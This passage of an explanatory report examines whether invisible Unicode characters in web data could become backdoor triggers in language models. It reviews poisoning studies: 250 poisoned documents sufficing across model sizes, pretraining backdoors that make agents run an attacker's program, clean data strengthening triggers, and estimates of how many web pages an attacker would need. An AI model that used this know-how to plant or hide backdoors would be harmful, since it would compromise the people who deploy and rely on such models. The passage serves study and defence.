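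Wei and colleagues also examined strings that nobody had planted. Programmers often post hashes, which are long, random-looking codes that identify files. They took hashes from the public training data of the released model BLOOM-176B and compared the model's loss on them with its loss on random codes. This comparison reliably detected hashes that occurred more than about 90 times among 341 billion tokens. Some of the longest were detectable after 12 occurrences.

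So a large model can memorize a meaningless string from pretraining after fairly few repetitions. It might also memorize an invisible sequence in a website's template. But the test measured only how well BLOOM predicted each string, so it doesn't show whether a memorized string would change the model's behavior when it appears in the input.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence on how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a model during pretraining, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Their trigger was a visible string, the word SUDO in angle brackets. In the poisoned documents, random text followed the trigger, and the models learned to produce gibberish whenever it appeared in their input.

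The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and rises when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but 250 documents were still enough, although they made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

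Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on. They found a similar pattern when they continued pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

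None of these triggers was invisible. An invisible sequence that survived cleaning could plausibly work too, because the model would still receive it as tokens, but the number of documents needed might differ. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to learn, and Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison in its experiments depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. The figure of 250 documents may therefore not apply to other models or behaviours.

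### Whether a trigger survives later training

Post-training is the further training that developers use to make a pretrained model a useful and safe assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive it, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such triggers can in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb, then used clean data to turn models pretrained on that sample into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program.

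One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in ordinary work. The other was a rare string of ten half-width Japanese full stops. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command after all post-training.

| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
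| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the poison never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. An invisible sequence would be more like the rare string than the file path, since ordinary requests seldom contain one. But even the rare string was visible, and Hu and colleagues added the poison to text that FineWeb's developers had already cleaned.

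These results come from documents that stated in prose what should happen after the trigger, such as technical notes describing the behaviour as routine. Documents that only showed examples of the behaviour generally worked less well. Stray characters left by a web page template have no such explanation.

Graf and colleagues found a different relationship with model size. They poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. After instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in their smallest model, but under 15% remained in a model about ten times larger. A general preference and a triggered action may respond differently to post-training, so neither result establishes what would happen to an invisible trigger in a much larger model.

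### When clean data strengthens a trigger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make a trigger stronger in fine-tuning. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the newly trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the comparison prompts.

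Their explanation is that the model must work out which feature of the examples goes with the behaviour. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together. The clean lists have the same task without the name, so they show that the name is what matters. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the expected strength of the behaviour, from 0 to 1:

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)]

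Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and the name. Their illustrative values are 50 for a and 1,500 for c. When q is 1, L is about 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples added.

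This matters for invisible characters because the web has plenty of clean text resembling any marked document. A developer who trained a test model only on a suspicious batch might find nothing wrong, even though the same batch could create a trigger in the full corpus. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues mixed clean answers with examples of cheating on tasks. Under the instruction that had accompanied the cheating, misaligned responses rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

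The effect may not carry over to pretraining. Clarke and colleagues didn't test it there, and their language experiments used only two small models. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 poisoned ones. Most unrelated clean text had little or no effect. More clean data weakened the trigger again once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents would normally be spread at least that thinly.

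Deleting the names from all the examples in the study reduced German answers to 0% in all nine settings tested. Deleting invisible characters from a corpus should likewise prevent them from becoming triggers. But it might not remove the behaviour itself. In a separate experiment, training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt, without a trigger.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

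Suppose that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough in a corpus of a billion. Their rate would be

250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.25 per million

At about 1,000 tokens per document, such a corpus has a trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as the largest corpus Souly and colleagues used. The calculation therefore extrapolates their result beyond the range they tested.

A random sample of n documents contains n ÷ 4,000,000 poisoned ones on average. The chance that it contains none is about e^(−n/4,000,000). The first three sample sizes in the table match the scan of new READMEs, the scan of popular READMEs and the 1% sample of Common Crawl described earlier.

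| Documents searched | Expected number poisoned | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5,835,339 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 12,000,000 | 3 | 5% |

Even the rate of hidden instructions in READMEs, one in two million, is twice as high as this. Most existing scans could therefore come back clean even if a corpus contained enough poison for a trigger.

Developers can search a whole corpus for a list of code points, so they don't have to rely on samples. It is harder to tell poisoned documents from those with harmless invisible characters. If 0.09% of documents contained invisible characters, as in the README study, a billion documents would include 900,000 such documents, and only one in 3,600 of those would be poisoned. Searching for the same unusual sequence in documents from unrelated websites would narrow the list, since a trigger has to recur.

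An attacker would also have to get the documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for text posted in website comments. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Of the comments they inserted in simulations, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the later filters. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would require attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their simulations used visible text and the extractor Resiliparse, so the chance of success could be much lower for invisible characters if the extractor deletes them.

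### Why stray characters rarely make a trigger

A count of invisible characters is not a count of triggers. Zero-width spaces appear in recipes, news articles and program code, with different text after them each time. The model learns that almost anything can follow. For a pattern to act as a trigger, the behaviour must be clearly more likely after the pattern than without it:

P(behaviour | pattern) > P(behaviour | no pattern)

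Stray characters can interfere with a planted trigger. Suppose 250 poisoned documents have gibberish after a zero-width space, and 900,000 harmless documents contain the same character in ordinary prose. If the character appears once in each document, gibberish follows it in only 0.03% of cases, so the model has little basis for predicting gibberish there. In the 250-document experiments, the clean text didn't contain the trigger, so it didn't contradict the pairing. A long, unusual sequence would avoid the problem. Li and colleagues grouped invisible characters because isolated ones gave weak detection in early tests.

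Accidental pairings are still possible. The spammers in Microsoft's study put tag characters inside words such as "funding". If a corpus contained many such messages and few other tag characters, a model might write more like a spammer after reading a tag character. Nobody appears to have measured this, but another experiment by Clarke and colleagues shows that a model can learn a broad habit from harmless text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 outdated bird names given to Michael and 20,000 modern ones given to other users. According to a fairly lenient AI judge, the model then responded like someone from the 19th century to 71.9% of prompts from Michael.

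The bird names were consistently linked to one user. Most invisible characters on the web probably have no comparable link, because they come from many unrelated sources. Researchers could check this by comparing the text after each common invisible sequence with similar text elsewhere in the corpus. A sequence that nearly always came before the same kind of content would be worth investigating, whether or not anyone had planted it.

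### Reaching the finished model

A learned trigger has no effect unless its pattern appears in the model's input. When Li and colleagues asked three public chatbots to repeat their 130 invisible characters, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all of them. ChatGPT returned 32 from pasted text and 33 from an uploaded file. If the 130 included all 97 tag characters, removing those would leave 33, the same number ChatGPT returned from the file. This is consistent with the evidence that OpenAI deletes tag characters before its models receive them, although Li and colleagues don't identify a cause.

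For that reason, a trigger made of tag characters would probably fail in ChatGPT, even if the model had learned it. One made of zero-width characters might still work. Cleaning the input therefore protects against triggers as well as hidden instructions, including triggers that developers missed in the training data.

How common a pattern is also affects who could activate it. Users might paste a single zero-width space by accident, so a trigger that simple would probably cause visible failures and attract attention. A long random sequence would hardly ever appear by chance, so an attacker would have to place it in something the model reads, such as a web page or a project file.

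### Released models

No public report has identified a released model that learned a trigger made of invisible or lookalike characters from ordinary training data. In the known examples, researchers poisoned or marked the models on purpose. BLOOM memorised hashes from ordinary data, but nobody has shown that the hashes change its behaviour. Under-trained tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" can also cause strange reactions, but not because the model learned to associate them with a particular response.

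The lack of reported triggers is weak evidence that none exist, because nobody appears to have searched systematically. Testing every possible sequence on a finished model is impractical. The 121 invisible characters that Li and colleagues used for their marks can form about 214 million sequences of four, and a tester would also have to know which change in behaviour to look for. If the training data is public, researchers could test only the invisible sequences that recur in it. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data to do this.
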